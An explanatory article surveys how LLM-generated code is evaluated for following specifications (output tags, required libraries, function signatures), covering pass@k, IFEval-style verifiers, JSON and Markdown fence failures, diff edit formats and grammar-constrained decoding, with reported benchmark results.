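# Specification-following in LLM code generation: how output formats, required APIs and fixed signatures are enforced and audited

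## What a written specification asks of generated code

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write computer programs from requests in ordinary language. These requests describe what the program should do, and often also how the model should lay out its answer, what name a function must have, and which library the code must use or avoid. The code's specification is everything the prompt and the project's files require of it, whether about behaviour, form or means. For years researchers mostly measured whether the resulting program worked. Newer benchmarks also measure whether it follows the rest of the specification, and the two scores often differ.

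A small prompt is enough to show the parts:

```text
Count how often each word occurs in a text file. Treat any run of
characters between spaces or line breaks as a word.
Return only code, between <solution> and </solution>.
Define count_words(path: str) -> dict[str, int].
Use collections.Counter. Do not call open().
```

The counting rule specifies the function's behaviour, which anyone who wants the counts depends on. The tags are an output-format constraint, a requirement on how the model lays out its response. A script needs them to find and extract the program. The line that begins with `Define` fixes the signature: the function's name, parameters, defaults and return type. Other code calls the function by that signature, so a call to `count_words` fails if the function is named `word_count`, even if the function counts correctly.

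The last line concerns how the code works internally. `Counter` is a class in Python's standard library for tallying items, and `open()` is Python's usual function for opening a file. A caller gets the same dictionary whether or not the code uses them. The maintainer depends on this line, because they have to read and change the code later and may want all file access in the project to go through one library.

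Both of these demands are realistic. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 Python tasks, gives "Use the collections module to count character frequencies" as an example of a library requirement. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes most of its 30 checkable instructions from the rules of a linter, a program that checks code for style faults. One of the 30 is to replace `open` and several older file functions with `pathlib`, Python's newer library for file paths.

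The division into kinds is older than LLMs. The ISO/IEC/IEEE (2011) standard for requirements documents has separate headings for external interfaces, functions and design constraints, which correspond roughly to signature, behaviour and means. For generated code, the taxonomy in *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) separates interface specification from library use, data structures and algorithms. The boundaries between kinds are not sharp. CIFE lists "Round the final output to 2 decimal places" among its constraints, but it counts as behaviour in the scheme used here, because running the function shows whether the output is rounded correctly. Compliance scores from different benchmarks therefore measure somewhat different things.

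### From response to verdict

The model writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a run of spaces. Under constrained decoding, the software that runs the model gives zero probability to any token that would break a formal rule, such as a grammar. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that this sometimes lowers correctness, because it can steer the model towards programs it would otherwise rarely write. Without constrained decoding, the model can produce a response that breaks the rule, and the violation shows up only at a later stage.

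| Step | What happens | Demand whose breach stops the response here | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | The model writes the response | None, unless constrained decoding is on | |
| Extraction | A script takes the text between the tags | Format | The response has no tags |
| Import | Python loads that text and looks up `count_words` | Format or signature | Stray Markdown marks inside the tags cause a syntax error; the function has another name |
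| Tests | A test program calls the function on files with known counts | Behaviour or signature | The counts are wrong; the function requires a second argument |
| Compliance checks | A program or a second model inspects the code and the response | Means, and any format breach that extraction let through | A plain loop stands in for `Counter` |

When a response fails an early check, its score doesn't show whether it would have passed the later ones. A correct function in a response without tags scores zero, the same as if the model could not count words. A response can also break an instruction and still pass. A friendly sentence before the opening tag violates the instruction to return only code, but the script still finds the program and the tests still pass.

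Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, built a pipeline of this sort. They asked for free-form code, code inside solution and code tags, or a JSON object (a common data format) with the program stored as a string. If the tags were missing or malformed, their script searched the plain text instead. For JSON, it tried direct parsing, then a search for the right key, then automatic repair, then plain text. They added a separate fix for double escaping, because models sometimes escaped line breaks twice inside the JSON string, which left a backslash and a letter in the extracted program where a new line should have been. Without this fix, pass rates fell close to zero. The script also logged which method had recovered each program, so Jadhav and colleagues could tell formatting failures from reasoning failures.

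A pass rate depends partly on how strictly the extractor, which pulls the code out of the model's response, enforces the output format. With a strict extractor, the score also measures format compliance, though a more lenient one removes most of that effect. It is harder to be lenient about the function signature because the tests have to call the function. Passing the tests therefore shows that the signature works for those calls, but not how the code produces its results, such as whether it uses a required API.

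### Four programs

Functional correctness means that the code gives the right results, which in practice nearly always means passing a set of tests. Compliance means that the code or response meets a stated requirement, whether or not the program works. The four programs below all have the required signature, and we assume each arrives between the right tags, so they differ only in what they do and how they do it.

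Correct and compliant:

```python
from collections import Counter
from pathlib import Path

def count_words(path: str) -> dict[str, int]:
    return dict(Counter(Path(path).read_text().split()))
```

Correct but not compliant, since it calls `open()` and does without `Counter`:

```python
def count_words(path: str) -> dict[str, int]:
    counts = {}
    with open(path) as f:
        for word in f.read().split():
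            counts[word] = counts.get(word, 0) + 1
    return counts
```

Compliant but incorrect, because without `.split()` it counts characters:

```python
from collections import Counter
from pathlib import Path

def count_words(path: str) -> dict[str, int]:
    return dict(Counter(Path(path).read_text()))
```

Neither correct nor compliant, since every count comes out as 1 and the means are wrong as well:

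```python
def count_words(path: str) -> dict[str, int]:
    with open(path) as f:
        return {word: 1 for word in f.read().split()}
```

More tests would not distinguish the second program from the first, because both return the same dictionary for any text file, so a person or a tool has to inspect the code. But `read_text()` also opens the file, inside the standard library, so the first program obeys the ban on `open()` only if the ban covers just the submitted code and not any code it calls. That is the natural reading, but the prompt does not include that limit explicitly.

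Zhong and colleagues illustrate the same gap with a Fibonacci function. The prompt requires a `for` loop, but the model writes a recursive version that passes all the tests. In a higher-stakes example from CIFE, the prompt requires a web service that registers users, validates their input and stores passwords only as bcrypt hashes (scrambled values from which an attacker cannot easily recover the password). The generated program runs and uses the requested web framework, but it saves each password as plain text.

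### Measuring correctness: HumanEval and pass@k

The usual way of scoring correctness goes back to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the HumanEval benchmark and Codex, an early code model from OpenAI. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's 164 Python problems by hand because the training data already contained solutions to many published problems. Each prompt gives the model a function signature and a docstring, a short description inside the function, and the model writes the body. Hidden tests, 7.7 per problem on average, then run in a sandbox that protects the host machine from the generated code.

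Earlier work often compared the generated text with a reference solution. Chen and colleagues objected that many different programs do the same thing, and they found that correct and incorrect programs had heavily overlapping scores on BLEU, a standard measure of textual similarity.

HumanEval mainly measured whether generated code behaved correctly. The prompt already contained the function signature, so the model had little chance of getting it wrong. Output format was not tested, because the evaluation cut off the output wherever the model began a new function, class or other top-level statement.

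The score is pass@k: the probability that at least one of *k* sampled programs passes all the tests. Drawing exactly *k* programs per problem and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore drew a larger number *n* (they used 200), counted the *c* programs that passed, and computed for each problem

$$
1 - \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{n-c-i}{n-i}
$$

The product is the chance that *k* programs, drawn at random without replacement from the *n*, are all failures. A model's pass@k is the average of the whole expression over all the problems. With *k* = 1 the expression reduces to *c*/*n*, so pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt. For a problem with 10 samples, of which 3 pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is 1 − 1/12, or about 0.92. The simpler estimate 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 0.83, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

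Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. The second figure overstates the model's usefulness to a user, because it assumes that someone who knows the tests picks the correct sample. The first figure, pass@1, is the relevant one for a user who receives a single program.

Passing also shows only that code satisfies the tests somebody wrote. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, which keeps HumanEval's problems but has far more tests (about 764 per problem, by Jadhav and colleagues' count), and pass@1 fell by up to 19.3%. Both versions have since become much less useful for distinguishing models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, describes function-level suites such as HumanEval as saturated and HumanEval+ as probably contaminated, meaning its problems have likely leaked into training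 data. HumanEval+ is now used mainly for comparison with older results.

The pass@k formula works with any definition of a pass. CWEval, a security benchmark covered in Kadam's review, counts a program as a pass only if it is both functional and secure. A benchmark could require compliance with the specification in the same way, but most published pass@k figures do not account for it.

### Measuring compliance: IFEval, verifiers and judges

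*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a widely used benchmark for compliance with instructions outside programming. Its 541 prompts are built from 25 types of "verifiable instructions", such as a minimum word count, a ban on commas or a reply entirely in JSON, which a simple deterministic program can check. GPT-4, tested in November 2023, followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model tested that August, did so in 43.1%.

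Even these checks can go wrong. One instruction requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that puts the sentence in bold has arguably complied, but an exact text comparison fails it because of the asterisks that mark bold type, which is a false reject. Zhou and colleagues added a loose score that also accepts a response if it passes after removing any combination of such marks, its first line and its last line. GPT-4's score rose to 79.3% under this measure. The loose score can produce false accepts, because a response that exceeds a word limit may pass once its first line is removed.

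A verifier is a program that returns pass or fail for a single requirement. For code, it can search the parsed program for a call to `open()`, as "Checking code against the specification by program" explains. An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether an output meets a requirement, and it can handle requirements that are hard to reduce to a fixed rule. The code taxonomy mentioned above, for instance, assigns "using pandas library" to a rule and the use of dynamic programming, a general method for solving problems, to a model. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, the verdict is only as good as the judge. In CIFE, GPT-4o-mini decides both whether the code complies and whether it is correct, so "correct" there does not mean that the program passed any tests.

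*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) notes that some models with only two billion parameters already scored above 80% on IFEval. The paper introduces 58 new types of constraint, checked in the same way, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on them. It concludes that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types. A high compliance score may therefore be a poor guide to whether a model will follow an instruction it was not trained on, and a rule like the one against `open()` could easily be such an instruction.

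Some code benchmarks now report both correctness and compliance with the stated constraints. *IFEvalCode* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives every task a separate check function for each. On English prompts across eight programming languages, DeepSeek-R1 was correct on 43.1% of tasks and compliant on 18.8%, while GPT-4.1 was correct on 36.8% and compliant on 23.0%. The scores are low partly because the annotators discarded questions that half of the models they tried could answer. The models' ranking, which reverses between the two measures, is more informative.

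Newer models have not closed the gap. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are models that read and edit files and run commands over many steps, on 358 tasks in real code repositories. The constraints covered how the agent worked and reported as well as what it wrote. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest system tested, met 70.1% of the individual constraints but met every constraint in a task only 19.0% of the time.

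## Output tags, code blocks and JSON: what format demands do to code

Compliance with an output-format constraint doesn't depend on whether the code is correct, so a correct function with a misspelt closing tag still violates the constraint. But when a program written to a required format fails its tests, the fault can lie in the wrapper, the extractor or the code itself, and each needs a different fix.

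The wrapper may be missing or malformed. Given the `count_words` prompt, a model might write `<solution>` and never close it, or put the function in a Markdown code block instead. A simple check catches both, and a second attempt or a more lenient extractor can recover the program.

Extractors sometimes misread a correct answer. The required signature contains an arrow, `->`. People who write XML often replace `>` with the code `&gt;`, so a model that treats the tags as XML may write `-&gt;`, which Python rejects. Jadhav and colleagues' extractor therefore converted such codes back. This conversion can also break a correct program. If `count_words` had to turn `&amp;` into `&` before counting, its line `text.replace("&amp;", "&")` would become `text.replace("&", "&")`, which does nothing, and the error would go unnoticed until a test failed.

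JSON has a similar trap. A JSON string can't contain a raw line break, so the two characters `\n` stand for one. Suppose the prompt asks for an object with the program under the key `code`, and two models reply as follows (shortened):

```text
{"code": "from collections import Counter\nfrom pathlib import Path\n..."}
{"code": "from collections import Counter\\nfrom pathlib import Path\\n..."}
```

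Both replies are valid JSON, and a parser turns each `\n` in the first into a line break. The second has the double escaping that Jadhav and colleagues had to correct for, so the whole program arrives on one line and Python can't parse past the first backslash. The extractor can remove the extra layer, but replacing every backslash-n would break a correctly escaped program that contains `text.split("\n")`, because it would put a real line break inside the quoted string. It is safer to unescape the program only if Python can't parse it as it stands.

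Finally, the format demand may make the code itself worse. For example, the model might use the right tags but leave out `.split()`, so the function counts characters instead of words. A single response isn't enough to show that the demand caused the error, because the model might have made the same mistake without the tags. Testing this requires comparing results over many tasks, with and without the demand, using an extractor reliable enough that its own errors aren't mistaken for bad code.

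### Code blocks that close too early

Chat models usually return code in a Markdown code block, between two "fences" of three backticks. An opening fence and a closing fence can look exactly alike, which causes trouble when a document that contains code blocks must itself sit inside one. Suppose a user asks for a short guide to `count_words`, as a single Markdown block:

````text
```markdown
# Word counter
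```python
counts = count_words("notes.txt")
```
Run it on any text file.
```
````

Under CommonMark, a widely used specification of Markdown, a fence followed by a language name can't close a block, so the `python` line counts as ordinary text. The bare fence after the example then closes the outer block, which leaves the last sentence outside it, and the final fence opens a new block that never ends. A script that saves the first block gets a guide that breaks off after the example. An outer fence of four backticks would have prevented this, because a closing fence must be at least as long as the one that opened the block.

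Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, tested nine models on prompts of this kind. Across their main set, 38.0% of responses had the right content but broken boundaries. That figure doesn't estimate everyday failure, because the set deliberately included prompts that required an outer block, where 95.5% of responses broke. When the prompt forbade an outer block and the model obeyed, the rate was 8.1%. To get a more realistic figure, Lee and Kang gave 16 models 248 requests from public logs of real conversations. About 2% of the responses had broken boundaries. The rate was 17.5% when the model had wrapped its whole answer in a block without being asked, and 0.8% when it had not.

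Newer models mostly avoid the problem by adding an outer code block less often. In July 2026, when the prompt required an outer block, GPT-5.6 still failed 97.6% of the time and Gemini 3.6 Flash 97.5%. Only Claude Sonnet 5 did clearly better, failing 34.7% of the time. Telling the original nine models to use at least four backticks for the outer fence cut their average failure rate from 96% to 65%.

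A more sophisticated extractor helps little here. When the inner and outer fences were of unsafe length, even an extractor built on a full Markdown parser failed to recover the intended code in 99.8% of cases. Python has a similar problem because its opening and closing triple quotes are identical. When a docstring had to contain literal triple quotes, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash never produced valid Python. JSON, which has distinct opening and closing braces, parsed every time. But the JSON test varied how deeply the braces were nested and didn't put programs inside strings, so it has no bearing on double escaping.

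### Does asking for JSON make the code worse?

Willison (2024), in *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON*, reports an early code-specific test by Paul Gauthier, the developer of the open-source coding assistant Aider. Averaged over five runs, all four models had higher pass rates when they returned code in Markdown than in JSON. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 60.5% to 54.1% and DeepSeek-Coder V2 from 60.6% to 51.1%, while the May 2024 version of GPT-4o barely changed (60.0% to 59.6%). The August version of GPT-4o scored 60.8% with Markdown, 57.6% with JSON and 56.9% with JSON in a strict mode meant to enforce the requested structure. Since strict mode didn't bring the score back up to the Markdown level, malformed JSON can't be the whole explanation, at least for that model, though the gap between the two JSON scores may be noise.

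The September 2026 experiment by Jadhav and colleagues is larger and varies more than the format. Real prompts often combine a format with a role for the model and some words about how much the task matters, so they varied all three, with three levels of each:

- **Format:** none, a JSON object, or solution and code tags (which they call XML).
- **Persona:** none, a generic developer, or a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience.
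- **Urgency:** none, a request for thoroughness and accuracy, or a production outage in which the user's job is at stake.

This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 prompts. Five OpenAI models answered each of the 164 HumanEval+ problems once under every prompt, which makes 22,140 runs. The experiment imposed the format only through the prompt, without constrained decoding.

To see whether the demands interfere with one another, Jadhav and colleagues compared each triple combination with a prediction that simply adds up the separate effects:

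$$
I = R_{\text{all}} - \left[R_0 + (R_{\text{format}} - R_0) + (R_{\text{persona}} - R_0) + (R_{\text{urgency}} - R_0)\right]
$$

Here *R*<sub>all</sub> is the pass rate with all three demands, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the rate on the bare prompt, and each other rate comes from a prompt with that one demand alone. The square brackets contain the rate predicted by adding the separate effects, so a negative *I* means the combination did worse than predicted. GPT-4o-mini passed 73.8% of the problems on the bare prompt and 79.3% with JSON alone. Adding the effects of the expert persona and moderate urgency gave a prediction of 85.4% for all three together. The actual rate was 73.2%, so *I* = −12.2 points, the largest shortfall in the study.

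| Model | Bare prompt (%) | Average without format (%) | Average with JSON (%) | Average with tags (%) | Mean *I* over triple combinations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 82.0 | −7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3 | 83.6 | 81.0 | 86.0 | −4.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 88.2 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6 | 89.2 | 88.2 | 89.1 | +1.3 |

The three middle columns average over all personas and levels of urgency. JSON lowered the scores of the two GPT-4o models by a little under three points each, while tags raised them. Urgency also helped, with GPT-4o averaging 80.8% without it and 86.2% with the moderate version. Personas made almost no difference. Scores for the GPT-4.1 models, which OpenAI had trained specifically to follow instructions better, barely changed under any of these conditions.

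Jadhav and colleagues summarise the GPT-4o results as a loss of 3 to 12 points against the additive prediction. Mostly, demands that helped separately helped less when combined. None of the eight triple combinations scored below the bare prompt for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o-mini, six of the eight beat the bare prompt, and the worst combination scored only 0.6 points below it, which is one problem out of 164. A ceiling on scores may explain some of the shortfall from the additive prediction. That prediction was 94.5% for GPT-4o with tags and moderate urgency, but no model in the study scored above 91.5% under any prompt.

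For GPT-4o-mini, the JSON combinations scored an average of 10.7 points below prediction, and the tag combinations 4.6 points below. For GPT-4o the order reverses, with shortfalls of about 1 point for JSON and 7 for tags. For anyone choosing a wrapper for these models, the actual scores matter more than the shortfalls, and they favour tags. The tag combinations scored at least as high as the JSON ones in both models, because tags alone had raised the prediction so much.

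The statistical support is also uneven. Adding the expert persona and moderate urgency to a JSON prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 79.3% to 73.2%, but the drop was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.076). The stronger result for that model compares its best single-demand prompt with its worst triple combination, and choosing these extremes after seeing the results makes a difference easier to find.

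The fifth model, o3-mini, writes hidden reasoning before its visible answer. It passed 59.8% on the bare prompt, 88.6% with JSON and 88.1% with tags. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that hidden reasoning means the model doesn't have to think and format at once. That might explain why the formats did no harm, but it hardly explains a gain of nearly 30 points. They call the bare-prompt score anomalously low, and adding any single demand, even a persona, raised it to at least 77%. Perhaps something went wrong with the unformatted answers, such as code extraction, but the paper gives no counts of extraction failures to check this against.

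### Formatting while reasoning

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether format demands lower scores, and if so why. Most of the dispute concerns tasks other than programming. *Let Me Speak Freely* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and three other models on reasoning puzzles and classification tasks, with answers in plain text, JSON, XML or YAML. Reasoning scores usually fell most in JSON mode, a setting that makes a model return JSON. Classification scores often improved, probably because the format narrowed the possible answers.

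Field order may explain why JSON output can lower scores. On a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field. Because a model generates text from left to right, the answer could not draw on the reasoning written after it. Tam and colleagues considered parsing errors as an alternative explanation and judged them minor. On the same task, only 0.15% of Llama 3 8B's JSON responses failed to parse, but its score was 38 points lower than with plain text. However, their error table also shows that 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers to a set of school mathematics problems failed to parse.

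In November 2024, Will Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company whose business is constrained decoding. He objected that Tam and colleagues had used different prompts for the two conditions. One of their JSON-mode prompts told the model that it "must use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. The plain-text scores also relied on a second language model to extract the answers. On one set of recorded responses, changing only the extraction method raised accuracy by more than 20 points, from 35% with a strict text pattern to 57% with the second model and 61% with patterns Kurt wrote by hand.

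Kurt then reran the tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and constrained decoding scored slightly higher on all three. On the last-letter task, with the same JSON prompt, the model scored 77% with the constraint and 73% without it, a difference of about six questions out of 150. This is good evidence that forcing the format did no harm there, but the comparison doesn't measure how asking for JSON affects accuracy.

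*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, April 2026) separately measures the performance lost by requesting a format and by enforcing it. It first compares plain answers with answers to a prompt that requests a format, then keeps that prompt and adds constrained decoding. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing, and none involved writing code.

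On the three reasoning tasks, asking for the format lowered the accuracy of six open-weight (publicly downloadable) models by 3.9 points on average, and forcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not raise accuracy. Most of the loss came before any masking, which can also distort what a model writes (see "Forcing the format: decoding that permits only valid tokens"). Lee and colleagues also ran into the extraction problem. Text patterns kept missing correct mathematical answers inside the markup, which made the loss look larger than it was, so they used an LLM judge for those problems instead.

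Models recovered much of the lost accuracy when they reasoned before formatting. Getting a plain answer and then asking the model to reformat it improved accuracy by 6.8 points on average over formatting in one step, with significant gains in 42 of 72 comparisons and significant losses in 2. Letting the model think in a separate passage before its answer gave a larger average gain of 9.2 points, but significantly reduced accuracy in 11 of the 72 comparisons. Most of the loss remained when the prompt instead included examples or a description of the format.

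Recent closed models hardly showed the effect. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano did about as well with a requested format as without one, or slightly better, while the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. However, GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points when constrained decoding forced it to answer mathematics problems in XML, often because it filled the answer field with a placeholder about solving the problem instead of a solution.

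In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) argues that the loss depends on how close a model is to its limits. The experiment used a control prompt similar in length to the JSON prompt, with the same analysis required in ordinary prose. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with a short prompt, 80.7% with the prose control and 52.5% with JSON. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3%, 53.7% and 34.3%. The longer instructions therefore account for some of the loss, but not most of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with all three prompts.

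Haiku's score dropped largely because its JSON answers ran into the length limit about half the time. With four times the limit, its score recovered to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit and didn't recover, so the case for "capacity" rests mainly on that older model. It is unclear whether stronger models are immune. Sonnet scored 93% with the full JSON format in one batch but 60% and 63% in later repeats, which Fan attributes to changes in the provider's service. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on competition problems, but with only 133 problems that could be chance. Fan also cites a 2026 causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

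Requiring JSON can cause almost no loss or a large one, depending on what the JSON has to contain. Haiku 4.5 lost almost nothing in Lee and colleagues' tests, which asked for little more than a reasoning field and an answer field. It lost much more in Fan's, where the JSON instructions ran to 1,774 characters and required several nested fields. When Fan tried a light format with one reasoning field, Haiku lost nothing.

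How much of this carries over to code is uncertain. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to constrained decoding for code synthesis, where the grammar may help make the program correct as well as control its presentation. Still, the `count_words` prompt says "Return only code", which prevents a model without hidden reasoning from working through the problem in words. In Fan's closest equivalent, a JSON object with only an answer field, GPT-4o's score on hard mathematics fell from 56% to 17%. Adding a reasoning field brought it back to 59%. HumanEval+ problems are short, and GPT-4o solves most of them without written reasoning, which may be why Jadhav and colleagues saw much smaller effects.

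If a task needs planning, it would be better to tell the model to put the final program between the tags and have the script ignore everything before them. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) use a similar approach during generation, letting the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token that starts constrained decoding.

### Edits that do not apply

Much programming work consists of changing existing files, and the response then has to describe a change. The simplest edit format is the whole file, rewritten. A diff lists only the lines to remove and add, and usually gives their line numbers. A search-and-replace edit quotes some existing text and supplies its replacement. Here is one for a version of `count_words` that tallies in a plain dictionary:

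```text
<<<<<<< ORIGINAL
    counts = {}
=======
    counts = Counter()
>>>>>>> UPDATED
```

The layout is correct, but the edit applies only if the quoted text matches exactly one place in the file. If another function also contains `counts = {}`, there are two matches and the tool can't determine which to change. If the file has `counts = dict()` instead, there is no match. Neither problem can be detected by checking the response alone.

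Gauthier's first tests, in Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks*, compared these formats on 133 Python exercises with the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models of 2023. Whole files in ordinary Markdown worked best. Every model did worse when it sent the same content through OpenAI's function calls, which package a response as JSON. GPT-3.5 often called an undefined function named `python` and put an entire program in its arguments. With search and replace, it often quoted the whole old file and then the whole new one, which is longer than rewriting the file. GPT-4 did about as well with search and replace as with whole files, so Aider adopted the shorter format for GPT-4 to save time and money.

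Gauthier later turned to a simplified version of the standard diff. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* attributes the choice partly to models having seen many standard diffs in training, since the version-control program Git produces them by default.

Familiarity has not made line numbers easy, however. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff*, trained the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B separately on each format and averaged its pass@1 over five sets of editing tasks:

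| Edit format | How it finds the place | Average pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | Not needed | 57.1 |
| Diff without context lines | Line numbers | 14.1 |
| Diff with three context lines | Line numbers | 33.2 |
| Diff with the shortest unique context | Surrounding text | 45.7 |
| Diff with at least three context lines | Surrounding text | 54.4 |
| Rewrite of each affected function | Text of the function | 57.3 |

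Cheng and colleagues' patch tool relied on line numbers alone and ignored context, which is stricter than usual. Even so, printing line numbers beside the source code raised the scores of the two numbered formats only to 31.1% and 37.7%. They think that scattered fragments also cause difficulty, because models learn mostly from complete code. Rewriting a whole function avoids such fragments, and it matched the whole-file score. It isn't always shorter than rewriting the file, since a change that touches most of a file takes more tokens to describe than to rewrite. They therefore also trained models to choose whichever format needed fewer tokens for each edit. On long files, this cut both delay and cost by over 30% at about the same accuracy.

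Search-and-replace edits can fail even when the model makes no mistakes. In *Copy-as-Decode*, Liu (2026) built such edits directly from known correct answers, and only 81% to 94% of them, depending on the dataset, reproduced the intended file. The rest failed because the quoted text was ambiguous. Liu proposes that the model instead name ranges of lines to copy from the old file and write only the new parts. With the right line numbers, this reproduced all 482 test edits. When Liu shifted the numbers at random by at most one line, exact matches fell to 15.5%.

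Failed text matches are also easier to notice than wrong line numbers. If the quoted text matches nothing or appears in several places, a tool can reject the edit and ask the model to try again. A line number that is off by one usually still points to a real line, so the tool edits the wrong place without reporting an error. Benchmarks can also miss this kind of error. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* page lists the share of problems on which a model complied with the edit format separately from the share it solved, but a well-formed edit to the wrong line would count only as a failed exercise.

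## Forcing the format: decoding that permits only valid tokens

Constrained decoding enforces the right tags, which a prompt alone cannot do. A program called a constraint engine rules out invalid tokens as the model writes. This doesn't change the model's weights or require a different prompt.

### From grammar to token

Someone first has to write the requirement as a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines exactly which strings are valid. For the tags in the `count_words` prompt, a loose version would be:

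```text
response ::= "<solution>" newline program newline "</solution>"
program  ::= any text that does not contain "</solution>"
```

As the model writes, a parser keeps track of how far the text has got through these rules. From that parser state, the engine works out the token mask, a list of which tokens in the model's vocabulary may come next. A token may come next if at least one continuation after it would give a complete valid response. The token that ends the response may come only after the closing tag. The engine sets every other probability to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1, which is called renormalisation. The software then samples the next token from this new distribution:

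$$
q(v \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{p(v \mid y_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[v \in A_t]}{\sum_{w \in A_t} p(w \mid y_{<t})}
$$

Here *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the text so far, *p* is the model's own probability for token *v*, and *A<sub>t</sub>* is the set of permitted tokens. The symbol **1** equals 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other. With invented probabilities, a few steps might look like this:

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | Permitted | After the mask |
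|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `Sure` 0.75, `<` 0.20, `<sol` 0.05 | `<`, `<sol` | `<` 0.80, `<sol` 0.20 |
| `<` | `solution` 0.90, `code` 0.10 | `solution` | `solution` 1 |
| `<solution` | `>` 0.98, a space 0.02 | `>` | `>` 1 |
| `<solution>` and a line break | `from` 0.70, `import` 0.20, `def` 0.10 | all three | no change |

In the first row, the model would most likely have opened with a friendly sentence, but the mask prevents this. In the last row, the mask has no effect because this grammar accepts almost any text as a program.

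The way a grammar is written can affect decoding speed, but not which tokens are allowed. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that two grammars for the same set of strings always produce the same masks. One of their example grammars builds a string letter by letter and needs a constant amount of work per token. An equivalent grammar builds strings by joining any two shorter ones. With that grammar, if the parser has to keep every possible analysis of the text, its work per token grows with the square of the text's length.

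### What the mask guarantees

With masking, every response that ends is valid, because each permitted token leaves a response that can still be completed, and the response can end only when it is complete. Alpay and Senturk prove this formally. Their proof assumes that the engine computes the masks correctly. It covers only responses that reach their end, and only whether they follow the grammar, not whether the code is good.

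A grammar can express some requirements of the `count_words` prompt better than others. The tags are easy, and so is the signature, since the grammar can include the whole `def` line as fixed text. The ban on `open()` is harder, because a grammar that excludes the characters `open(` would also reject a harmless comment about `open()` but would accept `f = open` followed by `f(path)`. No practical grammar can ensure that the function counts words correctly.

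Even when every token is valid, the output is incomplete if the model reaches a length limit before finishing. OpenAI's August 2024 announcement of Structured Outputs, its mode for enforcing a JSON schema, lists this as an exception to the guarantee, along with refusals, in which the model declines an unsafe request in ordinary words. Anthropic's documentation for its own version, released in November 2025, lists the same two exceptions. Google's documentation for Gemini guarantees syntactically correct JSON but tells developers to check the values themselves.

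A JSON schema lists the fields an object must have and the type of each. It can also contain descriptions in plain language, which the mask doesn't enforce. If a string field's description forbids punctuation, a string full of commas still fits the type. *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models* (Skripko, 2025) introduced IFEval-FC, a benchmark of 750 cases in which a parameter's description contains a rule like this. Even GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often broke the rules. A developer could move some of these rules into the enforced part of the schema, for instance as a text pattern, if the provider supports it.

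Where the schema does express the requirement, enforcing it can help a lot. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 programming problems and one tool, `run_tests`, which ran the model's code and returned the results. To use a tool, a model writes the tool's name and arguments in a set format, and other software makes the call. In 22 of the 100 problems, the model tried to call the function it had been asked to write, although no such tool existed. A more detailed schema barely changed this, and adding a place for the model's thoughts to the prompt raised the number of wrong calls to 59.

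Strict mode, which masks any call that doesn't fit the schema, cut wrong calls from 22 to 0. The number of problems with a valid tool run rose from 73 to 97, and the number solved rose from 44 to 61. This was an easy case because the schema contained only one tool name. With several tools, the mask would still have excluded invented names, but the model could have called the wrong tool.

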